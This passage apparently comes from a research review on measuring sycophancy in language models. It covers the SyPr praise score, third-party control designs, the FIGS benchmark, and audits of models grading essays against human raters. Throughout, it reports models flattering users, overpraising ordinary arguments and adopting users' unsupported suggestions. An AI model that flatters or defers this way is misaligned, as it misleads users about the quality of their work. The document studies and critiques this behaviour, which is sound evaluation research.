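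The control is imperfect because a user who mentions only one outside opinion may seem to share it. The third-party condition would then contain some sycophancy, and the method would understate the user effect. But users sometimes know more than a stranger, for example about the people in a conversation they took part in. Giving their opinions extra weight would then be reasonable, and the method would overstate the bias. The results of Shapira, Cheng and Orgad fit the idea that models weigh sources by how reliable they seem. The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, but when the user and a more credible source disagreed, models that changed their answer followed the source more often than the user.

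BASIL also includes a check that needs no third party. The model states how likely an outcome X is, and how likely a piece of evidence E would be if X were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model should assign to X after seeing the evidence:

P(X given E) = P(E given X)·P(X) / [P(E given X)·P(X) + P(E given not X)·(1 − P(X))].

If X has a starting probability of 50%, and the evidence is 60% likely when X is true and 30% likely when it is false, the probability of X given the evidence should be 67%. A model that raises its estimate by 10 points after seeing the user's opinion increases its error if it started at 75%, but if it started at 55%, it reduces its error by accident. Atwell and colleagues report this pattern in most models, but it is largely arithmetic, since raising an estimate that is already too high must make it worse. Across all cases,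 the changes in error were small and went in both directions. The 67% calculation also leaves out the user's opinion, so it counts even a reasonable response to that opinion as an error. The third-party comparison is therefore the better guide to sycophancy.

To adapt that comparison to praise, an experiment would need three versions of each request. The first would give only the essay, the second would add that a classmate thinks it is excellent, and the third would instead add that the user thinks so. The essay's author should be the same person in all three, or the experiment would mix the effect of authorship with the effect of the stated opinion.

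A small difference between the versions can be a bad sign, because the model may be ignoring everything it learns from the prompt. In Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's factual tests, where half of the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When a credible source made the suggestion, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, while Sonnet 5 adopted it 98% of the time. A feedback experiment can include a similar check by adding a fact that should change the assessment, such as that the essay had to answer a different question. A fair rater would then lower its score whether the user or a stranger wrote the essay.

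## Experiments that fix the quality of the work and the user's ability

Changing only the stated author shows whether a model favours its users, but a researcher has to know how good the work is to tell how much praise it deserves. In June 2026 Vennemeyer and colleagues published SyPr, a measure that compares the praise in a model's reply with the amount the situation warrants. They set in advance the quality of the user's contribution and how able the user seems to be. They include ability because they think the same compliment can be right for a child and excessive for a professor.

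The decision to fix both the quality of the work and the user's ability comes from psychology. Henderlong and Lepper (2002), in *The effects of praise on children's intrinsic motivation*, argued that sincere praise is especially good for motivation when, among other things, it conveys standards that the child can reach. Vennemeyer and colleagues concluded from this that warranted praise should depend on the value of the work and on what one would expect from the person who did it.

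### From compliments to a score

GPT-5.4 labels each reply one sentence at a time, marking whether the sentence praises the user, what it praises and how strongly. *Person praise* is about the user's traits ("You're brilliant"), *process praise* is about effort or a way of thinking ("You approached that very carefully"), and *outcome praise* is about the answer or idea itself ("That's a strong argument"). The strength scale has seven steps, from "Yes, that's correct" to calling the user's thinking "brave and wonderful", and the researchers convert each rating to a number between 0 and 1. For each type of praise, observed praise P is the sum of these numbers across the reply.

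The researchers separated the targets because they can affect people differently. Kamins and Dweck (1999), in *Person versus process praise and criticism*, had 64 children act out tasks that went well and gave each child one of the three kinds of praise. When a later task went badly, the children given person praise reacted more helplessly and blamed themselves more than those given process praise.

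Two more numbers describe the situation, both between 0 and 1. V is the quality of the user's contribution, and E is the expected ability of a user like this one on the same kind of task. Their difference,

Δ = V − E,

is positive when the work is better than one would expect from this user. Warranted praise for each target is a logistic function of Δ:

W = α / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁·Δ)).

This S-shaped curve is near zero for work far below expectation, and it levels off at α however far the work exceeds expectation. Excess praise for each target is the positive part of the difference,

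X = max(0, P − W),

and the SyPr score is a weighted sum of the three excesses. The researchers fitted the curve and the weights to human labels, and all three targets ended up with the same curve, with α = 3.2154, β₀ = −1.3351 and β₁ = 4.2306. Work that exactly meets expectations therefore warrants 0.67 points of praise per target.

Suppose three users each submit the same moral argument, with V = 0.6, and a model gives each of them the same reply. Two sentences praise the argument, with strengths 0.5 and 0.7, and one praises the user's careful thinking, with strength 0.4. Observed praise is 1.2 for outcome, 0.4 for process and 0 for person. These strengths are illustrative, as is the weight of 0.25 that the table uses for every target. The curve is the fitted one, and the expected abilities are GPT-5.4's own estimates for such users.

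| User | E | Δ | Warranted praise per target | Outcome excess | Process excess | SyPr score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old | 0.08 | +0.52 | 2.26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worker with a high-school education | 0.61 | −0.01 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Philosophy professor | 0.87 | −0.27 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

The same words about the same argument are fine for the child and excessive for the other two. The score also depends on how a reply divides its praise, because each target has its own allowance. If the model spread the same 1.6 points evenly over the three targets, the worker would get 0.53 points on each, below the allowance of 0.65, and the score would drop to zero. Because the score adds up sentences, a long reply with several mild compliments can also score as high as a short reply with one lavish compliment.

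### The test items

The items come from six domains, with 20 scenarios in each. School arithmetic and multiple-choice questions in chemistry and in economics have checkable answers, so the user's answer is either right or wrong. The other three domains call for interpretation. One is moral reasoning, and the other two use philosophical and corporate statements that sound profound but mean little, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". In these three, the user's answer is of low, medium or high quality.

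Users appear in three forms, which the researchers call personas. An explicit persona simply states an identity, such as "I am a math professor". A naturalistic persona reveals it over three to five turns of conversation, for instance by asking for help with a syllabus on group theory. A calibrated persona has a track record, so that a user with an expected ability of 0.25 has already answered a quarter of the earlier questions correctly. Calibrated personas exist only in the checkable domains, which therefore have 25 personas each, against 20 in the others. Finally, every item comes both with and without the question "What do you think?" at the end. That makes

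There are 13,200 items in total, the sum of 6,000 (3 × 20 × 2 × 25 × 2) and 7,200 (3 × 20 × 3 × 20 × 2).

Expected ability is the least certain input. GPT-5.4 estimated it from a description of the persona and four sample questions, and the estimates can vary greatly with how the persona is presented. It estimated that a maths professor would get 72% of the economics questions right when the professor simply stated the job, but only 22% when the job came up in conversation. The researchers' guess was 80%. For a correct answer, warranted praise is 1.49 points per target under the 72% estimate and 2.82 under the 22% estimate.

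The researchers chose between sets of ability estimates by grouping the personas according to each set and comparing how models praised them with how models praised calibrated personas of the same ability. GPT-5.4's estimates from the conversations gave a slightly closer match than the researchers' guesses, with an error of 0.130 against 0.137. But this check uses the models' praise to choose the ability estimates that are then used to judge that praise. Giving the questions to real teachers, engineers and professors would be an independent check.

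### Agreement with human judges

Whether the score picks out the replies that people find excessive may depend on who is judging. The two researchers agreed more closely on which replies were excessive (a kappa of 0.742) than the two schoolteachers did with each other (0.581) or with the researchers (0.454), so the line between warm and excessive praise is partly a matter of taste.

The table compares SyPr with other methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen excessive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen appropriate one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect method would give 1.

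| Method | Researchers' labels | Teachers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 as a judge, scoring from 1 to 5 | 0.700 | 0.699 |
| Earlier measures of social sycophancy | 0.763 | 0.708 |
| Observed praise alone | 0.851 | 0.758 |
| Observed praise and quality of the work | 0.863 | not reported |
| SyPr | 0.919 | 0.843 |

The first column favors SyPr somewhat, because the researchers fitted it to two-thirds of their own labels and tested it on the rest, while the GPT-5.4 judge saw no labels. The teachers' labels are a fairer test because the researchers didn't use them for fitting, and SyPr still leads by a wide margin. Measuring the praise and the situation separately evidently works much better than a general instruction to look for sycophantic praise.

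It is less clear how much accounting for the situation improves on a simple count of compliments. Including quality raised the AUROC by only 0.012, and including expected ability raised it by another 0.056. Judging by the overall rate, the held-out third of the labels contained only about 60 excessive replies, so the standard error is roughly 0.025. When the researchers fitted the measure on one model's replies and tested it on the other's, the advantage over observed praise alone shrank to 0.014 for GPT-5.4 and 0.030 for Claude.

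The teachers also provide weaker support for the idea of expected ability than it seems. Their instructions said that the same praise may be appropriate or excessive "depending on who the user is and what they contributed", although Vennemeyer and colleagues present them as outsiders who received only a definition of praise. The teachers could apply the rule in the instructions consistently, but the experiment doesn't show that they would have come up with it themselves.

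### Where models overpraise

People found excessive praise mostly where there is no answer key. The table shows the share of replies that the researchers labelled excessive.

| Domain | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Chemistry | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| Arithmetic | 2.8% | 17.0% |
| Moral reasoning | 49.6% | 29.6% |
| Pseudo-profound statements | 26.2% | 25.0% |

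The automatic score shows the same pattern. On moral reasoning, it marked 53.9% of GPT-5.4's replies, 41.9% of Claude's and 67.7% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's as excessive, but it marked only 1.3% of Claude's replies on economics and 0.3% on chemistry. The gap between the two kinds of domain is therefore reliable. The individual figures are not, since the automatic rate for Claude on moral reasoning is 12 points above the rate in the human labels.

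Outcome praise makes up most of the excess. Models rarely call users brilliant, but they often call an ordinary argument nuanced or original. When Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted compliments by content, praise for insight was the most common type in every model, appearing in 19.5% to 44.0% of replies, and the most likely to be excessive. Praise for getting something done was much less likely to be excessive. This fits the difference between domains, because a model can check whether a numerical answer is correct but has no comparable test for whether an argument is insightful.

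These items can't show that the praise is flattery in the sense of the asker test. Every contribution is the user's own, and the pseudo-profound statements come with the words "which I think is profound". A model that rates "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" as interesting whoever wrote it would get the same score as one that does so only because the user wrote it.

The question "What do you think?" made excessive praise more common in all four models.

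| Model | Without the question | With the question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.1% | 35.6% |

Half of the items include the question, so each model's overall rate should be the average of its rates with and without it. This holds for Claude (12.0%), Qwen (29.0%) and DeepSeek (32.3%), but GPT-5.4's two rates average 11.2%, while the paper gives an overall rate of 15.1%. GPT-5.4 ranks slightly better than Claude at 11.2% but worse at 15.1%. The overall rates based on human labels are 17.0% for GPT-5.4 and 18.6% for Claude, each with a margin of error of more than three points, so they don't establish which model is better either.

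Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that the question may lead models to infer that the user wants reassurance. A simpler explanation is that models have more opportunities to praise when the user asks for an evaluation. That can't fully explain the results for Claude, which praised slightly less often when asked but gave excessive praise more often. The rates with the question are more relevant to someone who wants feedback on an essay, because that person will nearly always ask for it.

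### Newer models

Published SyPr results seem to cover only these four models. Qwen3 dates from 2025 and the other three from 2026, and developers have since released several stronger models. The closest evidence on newer models comes from FIGS, the benchmark of ten-turn conversations by Pulipaka and colleagues, who tested eight models in September 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. One FIGS rule requires praise, criticism and blame to match the available grounds. On average, the models broke this rule in 16% of the sycophancy scenarios.

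That figure isn't comparable with a SyPr rate, because it includes undeserved blame of other people and because Pulipaka and colleagues built the scenarios to provoke failures. They drafted each scenario twice, and if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, failed on only one of the drafts, they kept that one. Still, the figure makes it unlikely that the problem disappeared with the newer generation. SyPr also has a gap, because it judges one reply at a time. In FIGS, 94% of the sycophantic failures that the automated judge cited came after the model's first reply.

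### Does praise follow merit?

Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted each model's items into ten equal groups by warranted praise to see how closely observed praise followed it. For GPT-5.4, average warranted praise rose from 0.04 in the lowest group to 8.12 in the highest, while average observed praise ranged only from 0.43 to 1.87. The other models were similar, with observed praise ranging from 0.51 to 2.06 for Claude, 0.81 to 2.28 for Qwen, and 1.29 to 3.06 for DeepSeek.

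Taken at face value, GPT-5.4 gives about 11 times the warranted amount at the bottom and less than a quarter of it at the top. High elevation alone couldn't produce this, because a model that added the same amount of praise everywhere would be too generous at the top as well. The slope is

(1.87 − 0.43) / (8.12 − 0.04) = 0.18,

so praise rises by less than a fifth of a point for each extra point that the situation warrants. In those terms the main fault is low sensitivity to merit, and if the model became less generous overall, its praise for the highest group would fall even further short.

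However, this reading assumes that observed and warranted praise are on the same scale, and the appendix gives reasons to doubt that. The fitted curve can't exceed 3.22 for any one target, so the 8.12 must be a sum over person, process and outcome praise. A reply could reach 8.12 only by strongly praising the user, the user's thinking and the user's answer, and models mostly praise the answer. If all of GPT-5.4's praise were outcome praise, the relevant allowance would range from about 0.01 to 2.71, and the slope would be 0.53 instead of 0.18.

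The labels used to fit the curve also can't show how much praise a piece of work should get, because they record only whether the praise in a reply was appropriate or excessive. The fitting procedure pushed the scores of appropriate replies toward zero and those of excessive replies above 0.05, and it favored curves that ranked the excessive replies higher. A reply with no praise and a reply just under the allowance both score zero. W is therefore an upper limit on acceptable praise, and a reply can fall well below it without being at fault. The exact height of the limit is also uncertain, because a curve that was free to take any rising shape matched the labels equally well, with an AUROC of 0.918.

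The finding of overpraise at the bottom still holds after this correction. Praise averaged 0.43 points where the ceiling was 0.04, and people who read the replies agreed that many contained excessive praise. But the correction removes the evidence of underpraise at the top, where praise averaged 1.87 under a ceiling of 8.12, because the labels can only be used to show whether praise was excessive. Praise may still respond too weakly to merit, but comparing it with the roughly 200-fold rise in warranted praise exaggerates the problem.

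The ten groups also sort the items by Δ rather than by absolute quality, because the fit gave absolute quality no weight. Δ runs from nearly −1 in the lowest group to about +0.7 in the highest. The lowest group consists mostly of able users who got something wrong, and the highest mostly of beginners who got something right. A professor's correct answer falls in between, even though no answer could be better. The comparison shows that GPT-5.4 gives beginners' successes about four times as much praise as experts' failures.

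To measure sensitivity to quality itself, one would compare good and bad work by the same persona. The design allows this, and the researchers have released their data, so anyone could fit the regression

observed praise = a + b·V + c·E.

Here b is how much praise changes with quality when expected ability stays the same, and c is how much praise changes as expected ability rises. A model that judged work only on its merits would have a positive b and a c of zero. A model that followed SyPr's standard would have a negative c of about the same size as b, because that standard depends only on the difference between V and E.

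### Ability or an absolute standard

Should we judge praise by what we expect of the user? The fitted curve gives these amounts of warranted praise for simple arithmetic when GPT-5.4 estimates ability from explicit descriptions.

| User and answer | V | E | Warranted praise per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, right | 1 | 0.05 | 3.01 |
| Engineer, right | 1 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Five-year-old, wrong | 0 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
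| Engineer, wrong | 0 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

The engineer's right answer warrants only slightly more praise than the child's wrong one. Vennemeyer and colleagues give an example in which an engineer solves such a problem and Claude replies "Great work!" and "Clean and simple!", which they class as excessive. But the answer was right, and the solution was presumably clean and simple. Nothing in the reply is false, so anyone who treats a SyPr rate as a rate of untruthful praise will overstate how often models mislead people.

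The researchers reply that SyPr does not test whether praise is accurate. They told the teachers that praise can be excessive even when the user is correct and the compliment is true. An adult applauded for adding two numbers, for instance, may well feel patronised. They also stress that no value-free threshold exists and that others can refit the curve to their own standards. A reading app for children, for example, might allow more encouragement than an adviser to professionals.

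People seem to tie praise to expectations, at least in moral matters. In *Praise is for actions that are neither expected nor required*, Anderson et al. (2024) asked 150 Americans to name one action that is a duty and one that goes beyond duty. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the praise deserved at 5.53 for the action beyond duty and 3.84 for the duty. Doing what is expected therefore still earns some praise, which agrees with the 0.67 points that SyPr allows for work that just meets expectations. However, participants were rating how much credit a person deserves for a moral action, not the quality of a product such as an essay.

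When praise depends on a person's expectations, it also reveals them. *The Paradoxical Effect of Praise and Blame* (Kaspar and Stelz, 2013) describes a classic scenario in which two students pass an easy test and the teacher praises only one of them. Both then fail a hard test, and the teacher blames only the other. According to a review that the paper cites, an average of 64% of participants in earlier studies inferred that the teacher thought the blamed student was the abler one. One explanation, from the psychologist Manfred Hofer, is that teachers praise results that exceed their expectations and blame results that fall short, which is close to SyPr's V − E. Praise from a model that followed SyPr's standard perfectly would therefore imply to some users that the model had expected less of them.

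Such praise is also hard to use. If a compliment reflects V − E, a user who doesn't know the expected quality, E, can't tell whether the essay is excellent or only good for a beginner. Someone deciding whether to submit a draft needs to know its actual quality, V, so an assessment should follow an absolute standard, even if encouragement need not. Bhattacharjee and colleagues come closer to such a standard in their own classification of sycophancy, where the fault is praising a user's plans or work "without sufficient critique", with no mention of who the user is.

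Which model does better can depend on the standard used. In the checkable domains, the share of Claude's replies that contained praise fell from 67.7% for the least able personas to about 51% for the most able, while GPT-5.4's share stayed between 55.4% and 60.0%. Vennemeyer and colleagues treat a falling rate as a sign of calibration, so Claude does better by their standard. GPT-5.4 does better by an absolute standard, because right and wrong answers were equally common at every level of ability and its praise varied little with the persona's ability.

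Models don't always adjust praise in the direction that SyPr recommends. When the quality of the work is equal, higher expected ability should make less praise warranted, but in *Marked Pedagogies* students described as exceeding academic standards got warmer feedback. That description also cut the share of words typical of feedback to weak students, such as "error" and "unclear", by 40% compared with a prompt that didn't describe the student. The models in that study are older than the ones Vennemeyer and colleagues tested, and they may have treated the description as evidence that the essay was good. If so, they used expected ability to estimate the essay's quality instead of to set the standard for judging it.

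Descriptions of a student are a poor substitute for real differences in performance. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) compared six models with an experienced teacher across three writing courses. Some models gave high and low performers different feedback, but only in the types of comment those models used most.

### Praise that falls short

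A model that never praised anyone would get a perfect SyPr score, because the formula sets the excess to zero whenever a reply contains less praise than the situation warrants. The score therefore can't detect a model that responds to a brilliant proof with a list of typos. Vennemeyer and colleagues chose this deliberately, since too little praise isn't sycophancy. The choice is fair, but a low score is not evidence that a model's praise is accurate.

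Too little praise may also do harm. *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation Revisited* (Corpus and Good, 2020) describes a study in which depression and lower achievement followed when children believed their parents' praise overstated or understated their performance. These beliefs may not have been the cause, because a child who is already unhappy may find praise less convincing. But the study doesn't support the idea that only errors in one direction matter.

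The FIGS results show how a score that measures only one kind of error could mislead developers. Pulipaka and colleagues used a system prompt to tell eight models to put accuracy first. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of sycophantic failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but in separate scenarios about the user's feelings, its rate of cold or dismissive failures rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A second prompt that also asked for proportionate warmth reduced sycophancy to 24.9% without making the model colder, although the researchers had tuned that prompt to their scoring rules. FIGS doesn't fill the gap in SyPr, because coldness isn't the same as withholding deserved praise, but it shows that reducing one kind of error can increase another.

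To make SyPr two-sided, the researchers would need a third label, for replies with too little praise. With all three labels, they could fit a floor as well as a ceiling and detect when a model praises strong work too little. Replacing the positive part of P − W with its absolute value would not work, because W is a ceiling and most good replies should lie below it.

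## Audits of models as graders against human scores

Unlike SyPr scores, grades can show when a model underrates good work. To audit models as graders, researchers give them a rubric and an essay, then compare their numerical scores with those of teachers or trained raters, which they treat as the true scores. The results show how generous models are in general, how well they rank work, and whether they can identify the strengths and weaknesses of a particular piece.

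### The many-facet Rasch model

Auditors often analyse the scores with the many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model from educational testing. A facet is anything that influences a score, such as the essay, the rater or the dimension. The equation is

log[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = quality − severity − difficulty − step(k).

P(k) is the probability that a particular rater gives a particular essay the score k on one dimension. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a score of k rather than k − 1, measured in logits. Quality belongs to the essay, severity to the rater and difficulty to the dimension. Step(k) reflects how hard it is for any essay to get from k − 1 to k.

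Suppose an essay has a quality of 1.5, the argument dimension has a difficulty of 0.5, and the step from 3 to 4 is 1. For a rater with a severity of 0, the log-odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are 0, so the two scores are equally likely. For a rater with a severity of 1, the log-odds are −1, so the rater gives a 4 in 27% of the cases where it gives either a 3 or a 4. For a rater with a severity of −1, that share is 73%.

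Measuring leniency in logits accounts for the scale's upper limit, because one logit raises the expected score a lot in the middle of the scale but hardly at all near the top.

| Part of the model | What it describes | Nearest of Cronbach's components |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How low the rater scores everything | Elevation |
| Quality | How good the essay is overall | Differential elevation |
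| Difficulty | How low scores tend to be on this dimension | Stereotype accuracy |
| Step | How far apart the points on the scale are | None |
| Remainder | An essay's particular strengths and weaknesses, plus noise | Differential accuracy |

Cronbach's components match the Rasch terms only loosely because the components are errors and the terms are not. Severity measures elevation error only if the human scores define zero severity. Quality and difficulty estimates from a language model's ratings indicate its accuracy only when compared with estimates from human ratings. The basic Rasch equation also assumes that all raters respond equally strongly to quality. It has no term for a language model that squeezes its scores together, so the squeezing appears only as poor fit.

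### Severity and correlation

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) audited 12 models on 2,377 essays from two public collections, with hypotheses and tests fixed before data collection. The first collection had 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which awards up to 200 points on each of five dimensions. Their human scores came from essay-correction websites. The other 1,400 were English essays by American pupils from the ASAP collection, each scored by two trained raters. The models came from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. Each scored every essay three times, except Claude Sonnet 4, which became unavailable before the English essays were scored. Developers have since released stronger models.

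On the ENEM essays, the models' average scores differed by up to 219 points, but their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. The table shows five of the 12 models. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error. The last column shows the error without elevation, which is calculated by subtracting the squared average difference from the mean squared error before taking the root.

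| Model | Average difference from human scores | Correlation | Typical error | Typical error without elevation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 | 181 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 165 | 163 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 170 | 161 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 | 158 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 | 153 |

Elevation makes up about 60% of Sonnet 4.6's squared error and less than 3% of Llama 3.3's. With elevation removed, the harshest model in the table has the smallest error and the most generous has the largest. Someone choosing a grader by correlation alone would see almost no difference between these two models. Sunkavalli also predicted that correcting for severity would change which models agreed best with people, but no change in rank was larger than chance could explain.

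Trained human raters differ much less in severity than the models do. On the ASAP essays, the two raters' average scores were about 1% of the scale apart, while the harshest and most lenient models were 15% to 33% apart, depending on the essay set. A group of 11 models will have a wider range than a pair of raters, but the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much by standard deviation.

Sunkavalli could also separate a model's consistent tendency to score a particular essay high from random variation, because each model scored each essay more than once. The social relations model can't separate the two with a single round of scores. Differences between essays on the same topic accounted for 57% of the variance in ENEM scores, and differences in severity between models for 17%. Another 14% came from particular models consistently scoring particular essays higher or lower than expected, and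 8% from random variation between repeats. Averaging several scores from the same model therefore makes the result more stable but hardly more accurate.

Outside education, too, models can rank items much as humans do but score them at a different level. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer ten questions about the hatefulness of up to 5,990 social media comments. A Rasch model based only on the models' answers ranked the comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.916. However, on a core set of 70 comments, all nine models gave high hatefulness ratings more readily than the median human rater. In Rasch terms this is low severity, although a high rating here is a harsher judgment of the comment.

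Sachdeva and Boudol also let each model's severity vary from question to question, and 30 of the 90 adjustments were statistically significant. The models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their overall severity predicted, but were generally more reluctant to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence. In Cronbach's terms this is an error in stereotype accuracy, because the models' typical pattern of answers across questions was wrong.

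### Harsher or kinder than people

Sunkavalli's results are strong evidence that models don't always inflate scores. Eleven of the 12 models were harsher than the human reference on the ENEM essays, and all 11 remaining models were harsher on the ASAP essays. The correction websites may have scored their customers generously, which would make the models look harsh on ENEM, but that can't explain the ASAP result.

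In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant marked 50 first-year bioscience essays from a British university under four prompting conditions each. The average mark was higher than the human average in seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt, though one of those differences was too small to distinguish from chance. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) analysed 3,041 answers to computer science questions at a Spanish university. Of the three models that graded them, one was strict, one lenient and one almost neutral.

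| Audit | Work | Average difference from human scores, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Sunkavalli | Brazilian exam essays | −19% to +3% |
| Sunkavalli | American school essays | −31% to −12% |
| Kay and colleagues | British bioscience essays | −4% to +7% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Spanish computer science answers | −6% to +13% |

A model's severity also varies with the essay set, the rubric's wording and the prompting procedure. Llama 3.3, the only lenient model on the ENEM essays, scored the ASAP essays 19% of the scale below the human raters, slightly lower than Sonnet 4.6 did. Rewording the rubric changed the models' order of severity considerably in English but barely in Portuguese. In Kay and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 averaged 3.6 points below the human markers when it had only the rubric and one essay, but 7.3 points above them when it marked the essays one after another in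 the same chat. Nobody knows why, but the second procedure is closer to how a student uses a chatbot over several drafts.

Opposite errors on weak and strong work can also cancel out in an average. In the study by Kay and colleagues, the models scored an essay with a human mark of 50 about 16 points higher, and an essay with a mark of 80 about 13 points lower. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with six GPT and Llama models on three sets of essays. The models tended to overrate short, underdeveloped essays that addressed the question, and to mark down excellent ones for minor spelling and grammar errors.

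Part of this pattern is a statistical artefact called regression to the mean. An essay with a very low mark is usually weak, but its marker was probably also a little too harsh, so a perfectly accurate second rater would score it higher on average. Kay and colleagues had one human mark per essay and an average of 66. If a single marker's reliability were 0.7, an essay with a 50 would really deserve about

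66 + 0.7 × (50 − 66) = 54.8.

A perfect rater would then seem about 5 points too generous, so the artefact would explain about a third of the 16-point difference.

Sunkavalli removed the artefact by using one ASAP rater to sort the essays by quality and the other to measure the models' errors. The models clearly compressed the differences between weak and strong essays on two of the four essay sets, but not on the third, and they exaggerated them on the fourth. Whether weak essays get an undeserved bonus therefore depends on the task. The bonus doesn't require flattery, since these models had no reason to think that the person asking for a score had written the essay.

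### New versions and anchor essays

Severity can also change when a developer replaces a model. Average ENEM scores fell by 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 and rose by 125 between Amazon's Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite. Sonnet 4.5 was 45 points more lenient than Sonnet 4, Opus 4.6 was 19 points harsher than Opus 4.5, and Llama 4 Maverick was 71 points harsher than Llama 3.3. All five changes were too large to be chance, and Anthropic's models changed in both directions. Sunkavalli accessed the models through a hosting service, so some of the change could come from the software that runs them.

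A student who got a 700 from Sonnet 4.5 and resubmitted the same essay after the update would lose 133 points on average. Researchers who compare versions by average score could likewise mistake a general change in severity for a change in sycophancy. Agreement with human scores also changed in four of the five updates, although Sunkavalli had expected updates to change only severity, which would make them hard to notice. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect the four larger shifts in severity, while the 19-point shift required about 100 essays.

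A model's known severity can be corrected by having people score some *anchor essays*, calculating the model's average error on them, and subtracting that error from all its other scores. Averaged over the models, the typical error on new ENEM essays fell from 191 points without correction to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Increasing the number of anchors from 30 to 100 therefore helped little, and most of the error remained because subtracting a constant can't change how a model ranks the essays.

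Two more elaborate corrections also adjusted the spread of the scores. A straight-line correction reduced the typical error to 154 points, but matching each model's whole distribution of scores to the human one left it at 178. Sunkavalli attributes the second result to overfitting, meaning that the correction picked up accidents of the anchor essays. Cronbach's formula for the spread suggests a simpler explanation. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180, and the models' average correlation with them was about 0.515. After removing elevation, the formula predicts

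- 180 × √(2 × (1 − 0.515)) = 177 if the model's scores spread as widely as the human ones;
- 180 × √(1 − 0.515²) = 154 if they have the best spread for that correlation.

These values nearly match the observed errors. The formula also gives a typical error of 180 for a grader that assigns every essay the human average, which is lower than the 191 for the models' uncorrected scores.

Grading errors matter most when a grade decides something. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays when the human scores would have passed them. Correction with 100 anchors cut this share to 10%, but the model then passed another 16% that the human scores would have failed. About a quarter of the essays therefore still got the wrong result.

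Anchors also have to resemble the work the model will grade. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar et al., 2026) compares 360 feedback messages on 90 students' explanations of short programs. OpenAI's o1 wrote 90 of the messages and nine teaching assistants wrote the rest. Three researchers who didn't know the source scored each message out of 10, using a rubric that gave no points for acknowledging the student's understanding if the praise was unwarranted. The model averaged 8.5 and the assistants about 7.9, although two assistants did better. The model was also more consistent, with 79% of its messages scoring at least 8, compared with 62% of the assistants'.

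Chen and colleagues then had o1 score the same messages. It rated its own messages higher than the researchers did and the assistants' messages lower. Raising all the scores to correct the assistants' would inflate the model's own further, so no single correction could fix both errors. The prompt did not name the writer, so the model may have given higher scores to a familiar style. It had also written its messages using a slightly later version of the guidelines than the assistants used, which may have helped it match its own reading of the rubric.

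### Halo and individual strengths

Halo reduces a rater's differential accuracy by making it harder to identify what is distinctive about an essay. High correlations between dimensions don't prove halo, since good writers are often good at everything. Sunkavalli therefore subtracted the Rasch model's predicted scores from the actual scores and measured how strongly the residuals correlated across dimensions.

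In the planned comparison, this correlation averaged 0.26 for the models on the ENEM essays and 0.15 for the trained raters on two sets of ASAP essays. The two groups had used different rubrics on different essays in different languages, so the higher average did not establish that the models showed more halo. When Sunkavalli had the models score the ASAP essays on the same dimensions as the raters and analysed both groups together, the models showed less halo than the raters.

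| ASAP essay set | Median model | Two trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

When the analysis left out the models, the same raters showed correlations of only 0.00 to 0.07 on set 7 and 0.26 on set 8. The measure therefore depends heavily on which other graders are included, so comparing halo figures from different studies is unsafe. Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether models show more halo than people.

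The models originally scored all five ENEM dimensions in one reply. When six of them scored each dimension in a separate call, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell in five of the six models. This test did not measure accuracy, though. A rater that chose every score at random would show no halo, so the separate scores may be more independent without being more correct.

When a model gives several scores in one reply, those scores can be nearly redundant. In the data that Zhao and colleagues analysed, the models' scores for coverage, reasoning and terminology correlated with one another at 0.82 to 0.99. For one model, the other two scores predicted about 98% of the variation in the coverage score.

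Bannò, Knill and Gales developed a more direct test of differential accuracy in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (May 2026). They used 140 English essays, nearly all by Asian learners, which 80 trained raters had scored on ten dimensions and overall. A Rasch analysis identified 12 raters who scored consistently on every dimension, and the adjusted average of their scores served as the true score. Three models then scored the essays, with a separate prompt for each dimension.

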